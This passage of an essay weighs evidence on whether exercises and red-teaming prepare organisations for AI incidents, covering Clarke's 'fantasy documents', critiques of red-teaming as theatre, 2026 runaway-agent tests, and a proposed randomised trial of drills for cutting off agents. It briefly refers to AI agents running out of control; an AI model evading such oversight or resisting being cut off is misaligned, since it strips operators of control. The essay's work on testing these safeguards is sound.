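None of this shows that tabletop exercises fail. A phishing test gives one person a few seconds of advice, whereas the supplier's managers spent three hours on a problem and then changed their plan. The study also measured only whether training changed people's behaviour. If an employer learns that a third of its staff will click on a message about vacation, it can change its systems instead, for instance by requiring a second proof of identity as well as a password. Finally, the study counted clicks on fake emails rather than real thefts.

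The study's most useful lesson for AI exercises is that they need a comparison group. If the health system had sent everyone the vacation email in January and the Outlook email in August, clicks would have fallen by about 94% without any training. The supplier's managers cut their delay from 50 minutes to 20, but the two scenarios were different. Nobody can tell how much of that improvement came from practice unless another group faces the November scenario without having practised in May.

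### Practice that only reassures

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for events such as enormous oil spills, the evacuation of Long Island after a nuclear accident, and recovery from nuclear war. Nobody had enough experience of these disasters to know whether the plans would work. Clarke called them "fantasy documents" and argued that they served mainly to persuade the public, and sometimes the planners themselves, that experts had the danger under control. Planners often did this by likening an unprecedented disaster to a smaller one they knew how to handle.

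An exercise can make a fantasy document more convincing if nobody tests what the players promise, such as the supplier's twenty extra call-centre staff. Participants' confidence is therefore poor evidence against Clarke's argument. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports that, after a pandemic exercise, more than 85% of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed they were better prepared. They may have been right, but people who had spent the day rehearsing a fantasy document would probably have given the same answer.

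The best reply to Clarke's criticism is that an exercise with a clear objective can show that a plan is a fantasy. The supplier's plan looked complete until somebody had to name the system owner. Pam and Cygnus both showed officials that they weren't ready, and the failure was that too little changed afterwards. The criticism applies best to organisations that announce they have held an exercise without disclosing what it found or what they did about it.

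Feffer, Sinha and colleagues made a related criticism in 2024, when they warned of "security theater" in AI red-teaming. They compared public examples of red-teaming with the research literature and found little agreement on its purpose, on what testers should attack and with what resources, or on what should happen to the results. They complained that readers could learn almost nothing from the word "red-teaming" about what had been done to make a model safe, though they did not deny that red teams find real weaknesses.

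Developers have since partly addressed this. OpenAI now publishes success rates for named kinds of attack, and Anthropic has rules for outside review of its Risk Reports, so readers can learn much more about what testers tried and how often they succeeded.

Developers have committed less to regular practice, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both dropped their promises to rehearse emergencies. The criticism that model tests are theatre is therefore weaker than it was in 2024, but it is still reasonable for claims about readiness, which outsiders can't check.

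### Evidence from AI incidents

No published study appears to have tested whether organisations that hold exercises handle AI incidents better than those that don't. The runaway tests of 2026 can't settle the question, because AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic monitored their tests differently, and outsiders don't know how often the people who responded had practised.

OpenAI says it holds exercises, but its on-call staff let a hacking test continue on June 27 after an alert. This doesn't show that exercises are ineffective, because the staff on duty may never have taken part in one, or may have practised for something different, such as a stolen model.

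There is direct evidence that red-teaming helps developers find and correct weaknesses, but not that it prevents harm. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 blocked the technique that Amazon researchers had found, but nobody knows how many real attackers would have used that technique, or how many gave up because of safeguards that earlier red teams had strengthened.

The crisis simulations by RAND and others have no real event to compare with. Research on tabletop exercises in cybersecurity, the nearest field, has similar limits. Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2026), in *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education*, describe 25 exercises with 743 trainees, mostly university students. They report more engagement and collaboration, based on questionnaires and discussions among eight instructors. Their software is more promising than these results, because it can repeatedly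 run a scenario under the same conditions and record how long each team takes over each decision.

### A better study

A randomised trial could measure the effect of practice directly. Researchers would recruit companies that run AI agents and randomly assign half of them to hold exercises. Every six months, these companies would hold a tabletop exercise on deciding whether to cut off an agent. The other half would spend the same amount of time discussing their written plans, so that extra hours alone could not explain a difference. They would get the exercises a year later.

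At the end of the year, every company would face an unannounced drill on a copy of its agent, using a scenario that neither group had seen. Evaluators who didn't know which group a company belonged to would measure the time from the first alert to the order to cut the agent off. They would also include some false alarms, so that a company couldn't score well by training its engineers to shut everything down at the first complaint.

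The number of companies needed in each group is about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the response time, and δ is the difference between the groups on the same scale. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 give the trial an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ at the usual 5% significance level. Suppose about two-thirds of companies fall within a factor of 2.2 of the typical time (σ = 0.8) and exercises cut the time by a third (δ = 0.405). The trial would then need about 61 companies in each group. This would be a large project, but UC San Diego Health randomised nearly 20,000 people during its ordinary security work.

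Waiting for real emergencies would take far longer. If 5% of companies had a serious incident each year, the 122 companies would have about six a year, and it would take about 20 years to collect as many incidents as the trial has drills. Drills are an imperfect substitute because the stakes are lower. Researchers could check them against small real incidents, such as a single record sent to the wrong customer, which are common enough to study. If companies that did well in the drill also contained small incidents faster, the drill would be a more credible guide to serious ones.

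The same trial could follow each finding for six months and record whether the company fixed the problem and whether the fix passed a retest. This would show how often organisations act on what they learn, which the disaster inquiries can't show.

A single large developer could test red-teaming by running a trial on its own products. Suppose it has 40 products and can afford outside red teams for only 20 this quarter. It could pick the 20 at random, fix what the testers find, and compare how many successful attacks customers and bug hunters report in each group over the next six months. The developer would have to monitor all 40 equally closely, or the products it watched more would appear less safe.

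Regulators could help answer this question at almost no cost. California and the EU already require reports of serious AI incidents, and the report form could ask when the responders last practised the main decision they had to make. After a few years, researchers would know whether the companies that responded quickly had practised. This would not prove that practice works, because careful companies probably practise more and also respond better for other reasons.
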